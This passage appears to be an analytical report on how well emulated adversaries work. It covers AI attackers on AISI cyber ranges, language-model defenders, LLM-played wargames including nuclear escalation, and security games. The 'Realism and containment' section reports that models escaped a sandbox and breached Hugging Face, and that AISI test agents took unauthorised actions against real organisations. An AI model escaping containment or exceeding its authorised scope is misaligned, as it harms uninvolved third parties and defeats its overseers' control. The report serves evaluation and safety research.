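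In Microsoft's CyberBattleSim, the translated attacker policy won none of its 20 games because it passed on every turn. The researchers then added a neural network trained to make observations from the two simulators look alike, and the attacker won all 20. A defender facing the attacker in the first test would have seemed invulnerable regardless of its quality.

Saika and colleagues also compared transferred policies with native ones on virtual machines. They report a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.085, where zero means identical behaviour. This is evidence that the policies behave similarly, but it doesn't measure how often the attacks succeed. They leave full results on virtual machines to future work.

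King and colleagues list the move from simulation to reality as a limitation of their graph-based defender. Engineers would still have to translate its simple actions into rules for real security equipment, and someone would have to study how those actions affect the network's users.

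## Cyber ranges that test AI attackers, with and without defenders

The CAGE challenges test learned defenders against stand-in attackers. In tests of AI attackers, the defender is the stand-in, but many of these tests have no defender, which changes what a success or failure can show.

### How AISI builds and scores a range

AISI's early hacking tests were the hidden-string exercises described above. These are easy to mark because a program only has to check whether the model found the string. But as Ghanem explained, they leave out much of a real attack. Most use only Linux servers, although company networks also run Windows. They have at most a handful of machines, usually all visible to one another, and few false leads.

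AISI builds its ranges from many virtual machines running on powerful servers. Engineers can install almost any operating system, put firewalls between parts of the network and run unpatched software fairly safely. They can also plant connected clues, such as a document on one machine that reveals the layout of another part of the network. Ghanem suspects that good ranges are scarce because the people able to build them are busy defending real networks.

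AISI's best-known range is The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a corporate network mentioned earlier. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the range has about 20 machines in four sections. Experts arranged its vulnerabilities in a chain that begins after the attacker has gained access to the network. A model's score is the number of steps it completes within 100 million tokens (the fragments of text models read and write), usually averaged over ten runs.

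Counting completed steps distinguishes between models that all fail to take over the network, but it doesn't show why a model stopped. AISI points out that the model may lack the hacking skill for the next step or be unable to sustain a long plan.

### Results on The Last Ones

In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range, in 3 of 10 runs. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached the token limit, so a larger budget would probably have helped.

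AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the range in 6 of 10 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Ten runs each are too few to rank the models precisely. Two models that each had a true success rate of 45% would differ by three or more successes in about a quarter of such comparisons.

A second range, Cooling Tower, includes industrial control equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview failed to complete the range, but it got stuck in the ordinary computer network, so AISI did not conclude that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. The newer version completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 runs.

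### What the missing defender changes

The Last Ones has no active defenders, defensive tools or penalties for setting off alerts, so its results show how an attacker performs against a defender who does nothing. A competent defender of the same network would do at least as well, since doing nothing is always an option. The success rate on the range is therefore an upper bound on the same attacker's success rate against a competent team, given the same budget and instructions. An attacker that succeeds in six of ten runs on the range could still have a high success rate against a security team, or could fail every time.

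These gaps also prevent evaluators from drawing conclusions about stealth. Counting the alerts that a model's actions would have caused doesn't solve this, because the model had no reason to avoid them. It might have worked more slowly and quietly if it had been told that an alert could end the attack. Ghanem hoped that defenders could learn to recognise AI attackers from range logs, but they may learn to recognise only careless attackers if the logs come from an unwatched range.

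A range without defenders can still support some conclusions. AISI says that Mythos Preview can at least attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once it has access to them, and testing this doesn't require an emulated defender because those networks have little defense to emulate. Such a range may be a fairly faithful model of a small firm where nobody reads the alerts.

Failures on an empty range are also informative. A model that cannot take over an unwatched network, despite a generous budget and good instructions, is unlikely to take over the same network when staff are trying to stop it. Empty ranges were therefore a useful first screen while most models failed them. By April 2026, AISI expected that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to show differences between the strongest models.

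### Zero Energy

On 1 December 2026 AISI published results from a harder range called Zero Energy, which imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the range has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no planted route to a takeover. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design.

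*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a range with three separate groups of Windows systems, for corporate work, management and research. The protections included encrypted or signed internal traffic and a dedicated computer for administrators. Each model started on an attacking machine with network access but no login for the company's systems. It received only the goal of gaining administrative control of the research systems by recovering a stored form of an administrator's password.

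| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

A twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated infrastructure fault. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its runs, which puts the 95% lower limit on its success rate at about 78%. The widely quoted time of 5 hours 18 minutes (for example in Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*) is from its fastest run.

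The result answers one objection to The Last Ones, that models only had to find a path the designers had left. In Zero Energy, the two Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its earlier ranges.

Zorz reports that no person or AI responded to the intrusion. The range ran automated endpoint protection, software that looks for malicious activity on individual machines, but it had no security operations centre, the team that watches a company's alerts. The median successful run of GPT-6.2 Astra lasted more than 15 hours, which might have given a real security team time to notice it. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI says the result does not show whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or cause real damage on a live network.

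*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, suggests that this gap matters. GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on simulated network attacks and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94%, but on evasion they scored 52% and 51%. Zero Energy separated the same two models completely, but a range with an alert security team might have separated them less. The comparison is only suggestive because Irregular's scores come from short, separate challenges.

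Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. AISI calls Zero Energy hardened too, so the two organisations seem to use the word for different levels of protection. The difference affects how much weight to give AISI's support for OpenAI's "Critical" rating of the Astra models, which is OpenAI's highest level of concern about hacking. One criterion for that rating is that a model can devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target, given only a high-level goal. The Zero Energy result is good evidence that the criterion is met if hardening means strong configuration, but much weaker evidence if hardening also includes people who respond to attacks.

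Other flaws in the range made the attack easier. AISI had turned off some Windows protections, including one for login credentials, because they did not work well inside nested virtual machines. This may have mattered because the goal of the test was to recover an administrator's password. A faulty router setting also let the models reach protected internal services without first taking over the outward-facing machines. AISI compares this to starting with a foothold in the network, and plans to test attacks from outside and from a foothold separately in the next version.

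The network was also smaller than most companies' and had no cloud services or real users. This gave the models less to explore but also fewer ways in, so it could have made attacks easier or harder.

AISI nevertheless describes the result as "a floor, not a ceiling". It gave the models limited budgets and no human guidance, and better supporting software might have improved their performance. GPT-5.6 Sol might also have succeeded with more time or different instructions. The test therefore understates what the models can do, but because it had no security team, it also overstates how often they would succeed against a monitored network. Nobody has measured either effect well enough to correct for it.

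### Putting a defender in the range

Researchers at RAND found the limits of passive targets in a different way. In an earlier experiment, they gave people eight hours to work on a set of hacking exercises with chatbots from August 2025. Novices and technical users almost never solved the harder ones. For *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (2026), Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues gave the same exercises to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which solved each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total.

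The researchers included no meaningful hacking knowledge in their instructions and stepped in only when processes stalled. They conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now solve these exercises. This is an inference, because the new test measured the agent and did not recruit another group of novices, but it is a reasonable one given how little the researchers contributed. In one case, a model used progress that another model had already made on the target. A real intruder could do the same, but an evaluator who wants to compare models has to reset the target between runs.

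Sperisen and colleagues add that AI may also be helping defenders, which exercises with passive targets leave out. They call for tests with active defenders who can detect and counter an attack, but warn that such tests are much more complex and expensive, and that the results depend on the defenders' skill.

Some contests had already tested attackers and defenders together. In the Cyber Grand Challenge, organised by the US defence research agency DARPA, automated systems attacked one another and patched their own weaknesses on an isolated network. More recently, Balassone and colleagues ran language-model attackers and defenders against each other in attack-and-defence exercises. They found no statistically significant difference in performance between the two sides, though this does not show that they were equal. Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) cite both contests in *Dynamic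 Cyber Ranges* but consider the infrastructure in attack-and-defence exercises too simple.

They therefore added language-model defenders to larger ranges. They ran an attacking agent against each network without a defender, then repeated the attack while a defending agent secured machines, watched for intrusions and responded to them. In both cases, the attacker had to work out its own route.

The defenders followed one of three strategies. In the first, one agent guarded a single machine on an important path through the network. In the second, every machine had its own agent, and the agents did not coordinate. In the third, one agent had full control of every machine and could apply the same security measures everywhere at once.

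The table gives results with Claude Opus 4.6 as the defender. The first two rows come from MHBench, an open-source platform, and use the most effective strategy. The others come from exercises that a commercial provider runs for governments, armed forces and companies. (Some of the researchers work for that provider.)

| Scenario | Attacker's result with no defender | With a defender |
|---|---|---|
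| MHBench, 6 machines | All flags | No flags |
| MHBench, 30 machines | All flags | No flags |
| Military intelligence exercise | 16 machines | 0 machines |
| Company network | 11 of 13 machines | About 6 machines |

The flags are hidden files or strings that show how far the attacker got. On the company network, the defender also slowed the attacker's progress by a factor of three. Adding a defender to the same network changes the result far more than most differences between models do. This is direct evidence that scores on undefended ranges do not hold on defended ones.

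But the size of the change depends on the rules. On MHBench, each session lasted 60 minutes, so a defender that delayed the attacker for an hour would appear to have stopped it. Scores were based on counts of flags or captured machines, so a defender that shut down half the company's services would score as well as one that removed only the intruder. The defender with full control tried to secure every machine within minutes, but most real security teams would first have to check what their changes might break.

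Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that these ranges will remain challenging as AI improves, because better models will strengthen both attackers and defenders. This helps with training but complicates measurement, since an attacker's success rate can stay the same from one year to the next even though both sides have improved. To measure an attacker's progress, evaluators also need to test it against a fixed defender.

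### How good an emulated defender has to be

The same study also tried a smaller model, alias2-mini, as the defender. On MHBench, it blocked as many flags as Opus 4.6 under both strategies tested. It also matched Opus 4.6 in the military intelligence exercise, where the researchers say that security measures already in the network sustained the defence. An evaluator who saw only these results might have concluded that the small model could adequately stand in for the large one.

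On the company network, alias2-mini detected the attacker ten times faster than Opus 4.6 and removed malicious software that Opus 4.6 had left alone. The attacker still took 11 of the 13 machines, as many as with no defender. alias2-mini had not changed the stolen passwords, and it had locked itself out of the network. Detection speed was therefore a poor measure of this defender's quality, and an evaluator has to check whether the defender can remove an intruder and keep it out.

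Even a good defender can mislead if it is slightly too alert. In an invented example, an attacker that completes a 32-step attack in 60% of unwatched runs faces a defender who notices each step with the same independent probability and stops the attack as soon as that happens:

| Chance of noticing each step | Chance that all 32 steps go unnoticed | Attacker's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 60% |
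| 2% | 52% | 31% |
| 5% | 19% | 12% |
| 10% | 3% | 2% |

If the real security team notices 2% of the attacker's steps and the emulated team notices 10%, the attacker will almost never succeed in the test, even though it would take over the real network in nearly a third of attempts. The gap between these success rates could be larger or smaller in practice, because real detection is not independent from step to step and a skilled attacker would try to avoid the riskiest steps.

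How good the defender must be therefore depends on what evaluators want to claim. To claim that an attacker can beat a company's security team, they need a success against a defender at least as good as that team, and to claim that it can't, they need failures against a defender no better than the team. An attacker that fails against an expert who controls every machine might still beat an ordinary company whose security staff have limited access and don't work at night.

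A failed attack also shows little unless the same attacker can succeed when the defender is switched off. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran this comparison, which rules out the possibility that the attacker was too weak or the network unbreakable. Evaluators could also have human testers attack two similar networks, one protected by the emulated defender and the other by a company's real security team. If the real team took two hours to catch an intrusion and the emulated defender took two minutes, the emulated defender would be too strong to support a claim that the company is safe.

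### Intrusions into live systems

Intrusions into real organisations offer a check on cyber ranges because the defenders are real. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed was backed by the Chinese state had used Claude Code to attack about thirty organisations. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, while people made a few important decisions. The attackers got into a small number of the targets. Claude sometimes invented login details or presented public information as secret.

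The campaign took place months before any model completed The Last Ones. A model can therefore be useful in a real intrusion before it can complete a long range attack by itself, especially if people guide it and can choose among many targets. The campaign's low success rate is not directly comparable to a range score because the public account does not describe how well each target was defended.

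Anthropic discovered the campaign by monitoring the use of its own model, a kind of defense that AISI's ranges do not emulate. AISI tested the Astra models with their hacking safeguards off, so its results do not show how often those safeguards would block an attack or how often OpenAI would notice one. Such monitoring may not exist for models that anyone can download, because their developers cannot watch what people do with their own copies. AISI found that one of these models, GLM-5.2, got as far on The Last Ones as Claude Opus 4.5.

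Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite a more systematic test of AI attackers on a live system. A team of agents called ARTEMIS looked for weaknesses in a university network of 8,000 machines and did better than nine of ten human participants. Unlike public reports of intrusions, such tests have a known starting point and count failures as well as successes. The public reports show that AI attackers can sometimes beat real defenders, but they can't be used to calculate a success rate, because they rarely include failed attempts or undetected intrusions.

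### Realism and containment

Some evidence from live systems was accidental. In July 2026, OpenAI said that its models had escaped a sandbox, an isolated environment for running software, and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI says its models escaped a sandbox and breached Hugging Face* (Fadilpašić, 2026) and *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (ABC News, 2026) covered the incident.

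AISI had its own incident the same month. It had given agents open internet access and disabled some of their safety filters to find out what they could do. In 10 of 122 runs of one hacking challenge, an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UK AI Tests Trigger Real-World Cyber Actions* reports 19 such actions between 25 and 28 July, so the first came about three days before the team noticed.

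AISI had provided internet access because a real attacker could use it to look up documentation, download tools and rent other computers. An agent without it may fail for reasons that would not stop a criminal. But an agent with internet access can also attack people who never agreed to take part, and even a small rate of such attacks becomes a serious problem over hundreds of runs.

After the incident, AISI paused its riskiest hacking evaluations. By 1 October it had tightened its controls on internet access, begun monitoring evaluations as they ran and reassessed their design, as its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes. It then resumed most of its testing. When it ran GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy in November, internet access was off throughout.

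Without internet access, a model's success is stronger evidence of its ability, because it lacked help that real attackers have. For the same reason, a failure is weaker evidence of inability, and GPT-5.6 Sol might have done better with outside tools and documentation. But internet access doesn't always make a test more realistic. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues saw agents retrieve published solutions to their exercises, which no attacker could do for a private company's network. Evaluators could give agents an offline library of manuals and common tools, with the solutions removed. This would provide some of the help real attackers have without connecting the agent to anyone else's systems.

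## Wargames in which a language model plays the adversary

*Shall We Play a Game?* (Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) defines wargames as simulations of conflicts in which the participants' decisions influence later events. Governments and armed forces use them to try out a plan or explore how a crisis might develop. A wargame usually tests the plan or the officials who have to carry it out, and the opponent is usually a red cell, a team of people who play the foreign power. If the red cell is too passive or too predictable, a bad plan will seem to work.

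A dispute over how freely the adversary could act followed Millennium Challenge, a very large American military exercise in 2002. The red commander, retired Marine general Paul Van Riper, sent orders by motorcycle courier to avoid electronic eavesdropping, then attacked the blue fleet with missiles and small boats and "sank" 16 ships. The organisers refloated the ships and restricted what red could do. Van Riper gave up command of red and complained that the organisers had scripted a blue victory. They replied that thousands of troops were waiting to take part in live exercises that needed a fleet. This was a fair reason to restart, but blue's later success was not evidence that its plan would work against an opponent free to choose its own tactics.

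In the 1980s, Paul Davis led a RAND project in which programs played the Soviet Union and the United States by following written rules. Nobody knew how Soviet leaders would reason in a major war, so the team built alternative versions of the Soviet program, nicknamed Ivans, that differed in traits such as willingness to take risks. An analyst could then check a plan against several possible opponents without deciding which was right. In *Artificial Intelligence for Wargaming and Modeling*, Davis and Bracken (2022) still want AI to help players understand an adversary's possible perspectives and miscalculations.

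Programs like these could only make moves that someone had coded, whereas a language model can read a scenario in ordinary prose and propose any move it can describe. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024) presents Snow Globe, free software that uses language models to run wargames from a written description, so a designer can switch to a new crisis by writing a new description.

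### Models compared with human players

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave the same wargame to language models and to 214 national-security experts in 48 teams. The experts played American officials advising the president. In the first move, a large group of small Chinese militia boats confronts an American carrier group near the Taiwan Strait, and the team sets rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second, the weapon has misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and the team plans what to do next. The two moves offer 21 possible actions, designed so that none is best.

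Three OpenAI models then played the same game, 80 times in each set-up. A single model simulated a whole team of six players, including their discussion. The researchers found no statistically significant difference in how often people and models chose about half of the 21 actions. By this measure, GPT-3.5, the least capable of the three models, matched people on 16 actions, GPT-4 on 10 and GPT-4o on 9.

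These counts probably overstate the agreement, because a real difference can fall short of statistical significance. With 48 human teams and 80 simulated games, if people chose an action 50% of the time and a model chose it 65% of the time, the test would usually still count this as a match. Even so, all three models were clearly more likely than people to choose to hold fire unless fired upon, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o were clearly more likely than people to let the new weapon pick targets automatically.

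The models' choices also depended on details of the instructions. The president's orders told players to protect American lives, limit damage to the carrier group and avoid escalation, in that order. Adding these orders made GPT-3.5 fire at the Chinese vessels more often. GPT-4 and GPT-4o did not, but they chose to hold fire less often. Longer simulated discussions made the models more aggressive, which brought GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closer to the human teams' level of aggression. However, all three models also chose more actions in total, which moved them further from the human teams.

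Lamparth and colleagues described the players on a team as all strict pacifists or all aggressive sociopaths. Neither description made a statistically significant difference to what any of the three models chose. This is a serious problem for designers who hope to get a particular opponent by describing it to a model. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may respond better to such descriptions, but designers need to check whether they do.

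In this game, the people and the models played the American side, while a script decided whether China escalated or tried to keep the status quo. The study therefore measures how well models imitate experts who are mostly playing their own government. Even if the models matched the experts perfectly, the result would reveal little about how well a model could play China.

Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, had six newer models make decisions for a range of governments and organisations. They compared the results with four exercises for American graduate students, on the Middle East, Taiwan, the Arctic and a wildfire. Each group of students played one actor, such as Qatar or Russia, and in each round chose one economic, one security and one political action from lists of three to six. This table gives the share of decisions on which each model chose the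 same action as the students:

| Model | Round 1 (63 decisions) | Round 2 (45 decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 54% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53% | 26% |
| Mistral 3 | 48% | 16% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 46% | 33% |
| Qwen 3.5-Plus | 32% | 27% |
| Grok 4.1 | 25% | 23% |

Choosing at random would match the students between 17% and 33% of the time, depending on the length of the list. Four of the models did better than that in the first round, but none clearly did in the second.

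Solopova and colleagues suggest that models and people agree less as a scenario becomes more complicated. The study's design could also explain much of the second-round drop in agreement. The students heard the results of the first round before choosing again, but the prompt asked each model for both rounds at once, so the models made their second-round choices without knowing what had happened. The wildfire exercise, which produced the highest agreement, had only one round, so it could not raise the second-round figures.

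The comparison also uses little human data. The exercises had 22 actors between them, so 63 decisions amount to about one group of students per actor. If a second group would have agreed with the first only half the time, then 54% is about as close to human play as a model could get. This is plausible, since *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) found that human play in a game about racing to develop AI covered a much broader range than the play of individual models.

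About a third of the models' written reasons were mainly about stability and de-escalation, and few contained openly adversarial reasoning. A model that rarely gives openly adversarial reasons may be a poor substitute for a government that wants to intimidate its neighbours.

### ChatGPT as Russia

Experts can also judge whether a simulated adversary behaved realistically. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a game that the National Security Institute at George Mason University ran in November 2025. Fifteen defence attachés and senior military representatives from twelve NATO countries played the alliance, and ChatGPT 4.0 played Russia. The crisis begins when a Russian drilling platform, escorted by warships, anchors in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard.

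The game lasted five turns. Each turn, the allies had thirty minutes to agree on a response by majority, while ChatGPT produced a single Russian decision that could combine several actions. A gamemaster checked its output for obvious errors but did not rewrite it. Afterwards, the attachés and four Russia specialists who had not taken part judged how plausible ChatGPT's behaviour was.

The judges recognised how the simulated Russia applied pressure short of open war. When Norway tried to board the platform, Russia blocked the approach with armed coast guard ships, protested at the United Nations and banned exports of Arctic crude oil. It also released staged footage that made the boarding look like aggression, and began deniable underwater operations. The attachés found that such combinations of moves forced them into difficult choices like those in real confrontations with Russia.

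The judges also found a lot missing from the simulated Russia. It never made a direct nuclear threat, never reacted out of proportion and never used personal contacts between heads of state to apply pressure. One expert called it logical and measured, and said the Kremlin does not always behave that way. Another described Russia's real approach as a repeated game of chicken, which hardly appeared in the wargame. Every simulated Russian operation went smoothly, whereas real ones suffer from supply problems, corruption and false reports to superiors.

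ChatGPT also made factual errors. It based a "Scientific Safety Zone" on a 1974 maritime treaty that does not provide for such zones, as the Latvian attaché pointed out during play. It offered Poland better terms for liquefied natural gas, which Russia does not sell to Poland.

The institute's prompt probably caused some of the caution the judges noticed. The institute told ChatGPT to weigh its options with a scoring model that included a penalty for escalation, calculated from the risks of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and unrest at home. Wolfe names this penalty as a likely cause, along with language models' tendency to produce reasonable, consensus-style answers. The game used only one version of the prompt, so it can't show how much each contributed. Replaying the same turns without the penalty would have been an easy way to find out.

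The prompt also explains other criticisms. It gave the Putin regime more weight than any other Russian institution but included nothing about Putin's attitude to risk, and it left out Russian military intelligence. If NATO used force, the defence ministry's weight rose by 0.1, too little to change Russia's behaviour noticeably. The judges were therefore assessing the prompt's description of Russia as much as ChatGPT itself.

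### Nuclear use and the rules of the game

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) simulated a crisis between two invented nuclear powers, each led by a language model. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair met six times, and each model played a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games. On each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and at the same time chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

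In 20 of the 21 games (95%), at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for military targets in a war zone. The exception appears to be the game between two copies of GPT-5.2, which ran for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. Eight of the 30 options were concessions, and no model ever chose one.

Several features of the game encouraged escalation. Some scenarios had a deadline, after which the side that was behind would lose. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in all of its games with a deadline and in 17% of those without one. Payne warns that this comparison does not fully isolate the effect of deadlines, because only particular scenarios had them. Some scenarios also included a warning that an opportunity might not come again, and the briefing described one of the two leaders as unpredictable. While playing that leader, Gemini wrote that its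 unpredictability was a deliberate tool, but this may reflect the briefing as much as the model.

The program also simulated accidents by occasionally replacing a player's action with a more extreme one. Only that player knew it was an accident. Accidents occurred in 86% of games and caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars. Payne's figures for each level of escalation include these accidents, so some of the tactical nuclear use may also have been accidental.

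Payne's game had no human players. Payne argues that such simulations are useful only if researchers calibrate them against known patterns of human reasoning, but there is almost nothing to calibrate against for nuclear use. No crisis between great powers has led to nuclear use, and Payne notes that the record covers only about 80 years. Researchers could at least give human experts the same scenarios, options and deadlines. If the experts also used nuclear weapons in most games, the game's design would explain the models' nuclear use better than anything peculiar to the models.

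In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) expected similar escalation in their own game, in which AI players ran two nuclear-armed countries with an old border dispute. In the first version, the countries carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. League and Dawson then gave one country, Red, some tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without the demonstrations. In the third version, Red had the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

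League and Dawson suggest that a game's objectives drive escalation. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) had attributed it to the models' training text, which often discusses coercion and deterrence but relatively rarely de-escalation. League and Dawson acknowledge that they cannot determine which explanation is right from three versions of the game with only a few runs each.

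Chance is one reason two versions can produce different results. Suppose researchers run each version three times, and all three runs of one version end in nuclear use while none of the other's do. Even if the two versions were equally dangerous, three nuclear outcomes in six runs would all come from the same version one time in ten.

More runs would solve that problem but would not explain why their results differed from Payne's. In League and Dawson's first two versions, the players set their own goals. They also described their moves freely, while Payne's players chose from a menu that included many nuclear options. Either or both of these differences could matter. A better experiment would use the same models and crisis in four versions, pairing an assigned objective or none with free moves or a menu. With 30 runs of each version, the margin of error on the effect of the objective would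 be about 18 percentage points.

Both explanations could also be true. A model might escalate only when it has something to win, and then choose its moves based on what its training data says about coercion. To separate the effect of the game from that of the model, researchers need to run the same version of the game with different models and with people.

Small changes in wording can affect a model's behavior as much as the objective it is given. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated an earlier wargame by Rivera and colleagues, with a small model, Mistral-7B, playing all eight countries. When they added a short instruction to think privately about ways to de-escalate before acting, average escalation scores fell by 57% and nuclear actions disappeared. Reducing the randomness of the model's output without changing the instructions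 lowered the scores by 48%.

Elbaum and Panter see this as good news for officials who want calm advice from a model. For a designer who wants a realistic adversary, this means one sentence can determine how aggressive the adversary is, and the designer needs evidence from outside the game to know which sentence is right. Even the same wording may not produce consistent decisions. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites research in which rerunning the same crisis prompt changed the models' decisions.

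### Imitating people who imitate an adversary

A human red cell and people's writing about a foreign government are both substitutes for the real adversary, so a model that imitates either is a further step removed. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), in which models play governments in a dispute over Greenland, states that its measurements of model behavior reflect patterns in the training data about how people expect leaders to act. The study has no human players for comparison.

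The total variation distance D, used earlier to bound the error from an imperfect opponent model, also shows how the two substitutions combine. Let m be the model, h the human red cell and r the real adversary. Then

D(m, r) ≤ D(m, h) + D(h, r).

Studies that compare models with human players give some idea of D(m, h), the distance between the model and the human red cell, but D(h, r), the distance between the red cell and the real adversary, is usually unknown. Suppose D(m, h) is 0.1 and D(h, r) is 0.4. The model is then between 0.3 and 0.5 away from the real adversary, and even a perfect copy of the red cell would be 0.4 away. A model could also be closer to the real adversary than the human players are, but a comparison with those players would treat the difference as an error.

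Expert judges who compare the model directly with what they know of the real government are checking whether it matches their own expectations. In September 1962, when Soviet nuclear missiles were already arriving in Cuba, an American intelligence estimate judged that the Soviet Union was unlikely to base them there because this would not fit its past behaviour. A model that correctly predicted Khrushchev's decision might have failed an expert plausibility test that month.

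Experts can also find inaccurate moves plausible, because a competent model rarely produces moves that look absurd. Suppose they would call 90% of accurate moves realistic, but also 70% of inaccurate ones. If half of a model's moves are accurate, the experts' approval raises the chance that a move is accurate only from 50% to 56%.

The judges of the Arctic game also had no human red cell to compare with the model, so nobody knows whether they would have rated people playing Russia any higher. Wolfe proposes using the judges' comments to improve the next prompt, adding a leadership profile and triggers such as humiliation. The same judges would then probably find the adversary more realistic, but this would show only that the new prompt described Russia as they do. A fairer test would give new judges unlabelled records of play by the model, by a human red cell and by a deliberately inaccurate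 version of the model. If they could not pick out the inaccurate version, their approval of the others would be weak evidence of fidelity.

*GPS-Bench* (2026) cites a review that found that 15 of 35 studies of simulated people and institutions relied on plausibility alone. It instead reconstructs the people and groups in a policy dispute from public records, then scores the simulated versions against what the real ones did. This is a better test because a simulation can seem plausible to experts and still not match the record. However, a past event may be in the model's training data, so researchers need events from after that data ends. Crises between nuclear powers are also too rare to provide many cases.

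### What simulated adversaries are useful for

One argument for using models is that they can play many more games than people. Payne's 21 games produced about 780,000 words of reasoning, three times as many as in the recorded discussions of Kennedy's advisers during the Cuban missile crisis. League and Dawson point out that most wargames that claim to be analytic have too few runs and too few controls to support statistical conclusions. Models could fix this, but extra runs do not make a model, or any other stand-in, a more realistic opponent.

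Models can also play several different adversaries against one plan, as RAND's Ivans did. A CIA article (2025) describes a Snow Globe experiment in which six human players worked with AI agents, each with a set temperament. Designers who rely on such labels should check that they change how the agents play, because even "pacifist" and "sociopath" made no clear difference in Lamparth and colleagues' game. Using different models may create more variety. In one of Payne's scenarios, the game between Claude and Gemini escalated to threats of strategic nuclear strikes, while two copies of GPT-5.2 stopped at signalling. A plan that works against both kinds of opponent is a safer choice than one that works against only one, even if neither resembles the real adversary.

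Finding surprises is the use that depends least on behavioural fidelity. In the Arctic game, ChatGPT combined a UN protest with staged footage, which split the allies between those who wanted to keep pushing and those who feared a public-relations defeat. A real adversary could exploit that division even if it would not have thought of the move itself. But a successful move in a wargame is weaker evidence than a successful break-in on a cyber range, because its effect depends on how the players and the gamemaster react. Someone therefore has to check whether the adversary could really make the move. The offer of gas to Poland would fail this check. The invented safety zone might pass, since a government can make a false legal claim and still benefit from the argument it causes among its opponents.

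Worman and Rooney, writing in Defense One, accept some uses of AI in wargames, such as running many variations of an established game on a well-studied topic, because analysts can check the results by other methods. They object most to using it for unfamiliar problems and for studying why people choose as they do. People are good at reading other people but often misread machines, so a game with an AI adversary may reveal more about how officials react to software than about the crisis being simulated.

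The Arctic game gives their warning some support. Participants complained that they could not work out Russia's intentions, and judging intentions is a large part of managing a real crisis. Some also felt constantly pressured by the speed of ChatGPT's replies, which a real government probably could not have matched. Either problem could have changed the allies' decisions, and the game had no human-run version for comparison.

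The drawback of their rule is that analysts can cross-check an AI adversary only on the topics they already understand best. *Human-Simulation Interaction* (2026) suggests a way to use models on less familiar problems, by treating simulations as a way to explore possibilities instead of a way to predict the future. A planner could then report that an invented legal claim divided the allies in the game and ask how they would respond to one. But the game would give the planner no basis for estimating how likely Russia is to make such a claim.

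## Emulated people compared with real people

Researchers can compare a model of people directly with the people it imitates when those people act often enough to leave records, as poachers and customers do, or when volunteers can be paid to play attackers in a laboratory. Crises between nuclear powers are too rare to show whether a simulated adversary behaves like the real one.

### Security games and quantal response

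In a security game, a defender has too few guards for all the targets, and an attacker chooses one target. The defender sets the probability that a guard will be at each target. The attacker knows these probabilities but not where the guards are that day. Let x be the probability of a guard at target i, R the attacker's reward for success and P the (negative) penalty for getting caught. The target's expected value to the attacker is

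Uᵢ = (1 − xᵢ)Rᵢ + xᵢPᵢ.

The first security programs based on such games, including one at Los Angeles airport, assumed that the attacker always picks the target with the highest expected value. Quantal response assumes instead that the chance of choosing a target rises with its value:

qᵢ = exp(λUᵢ) / Σₖ exp(λUₖ).

The number λ measures how closely the attacker follows expected value. At λ = 0 the attacker chooses at random, and as λ grows the attacker comes closer to always making the best choice.

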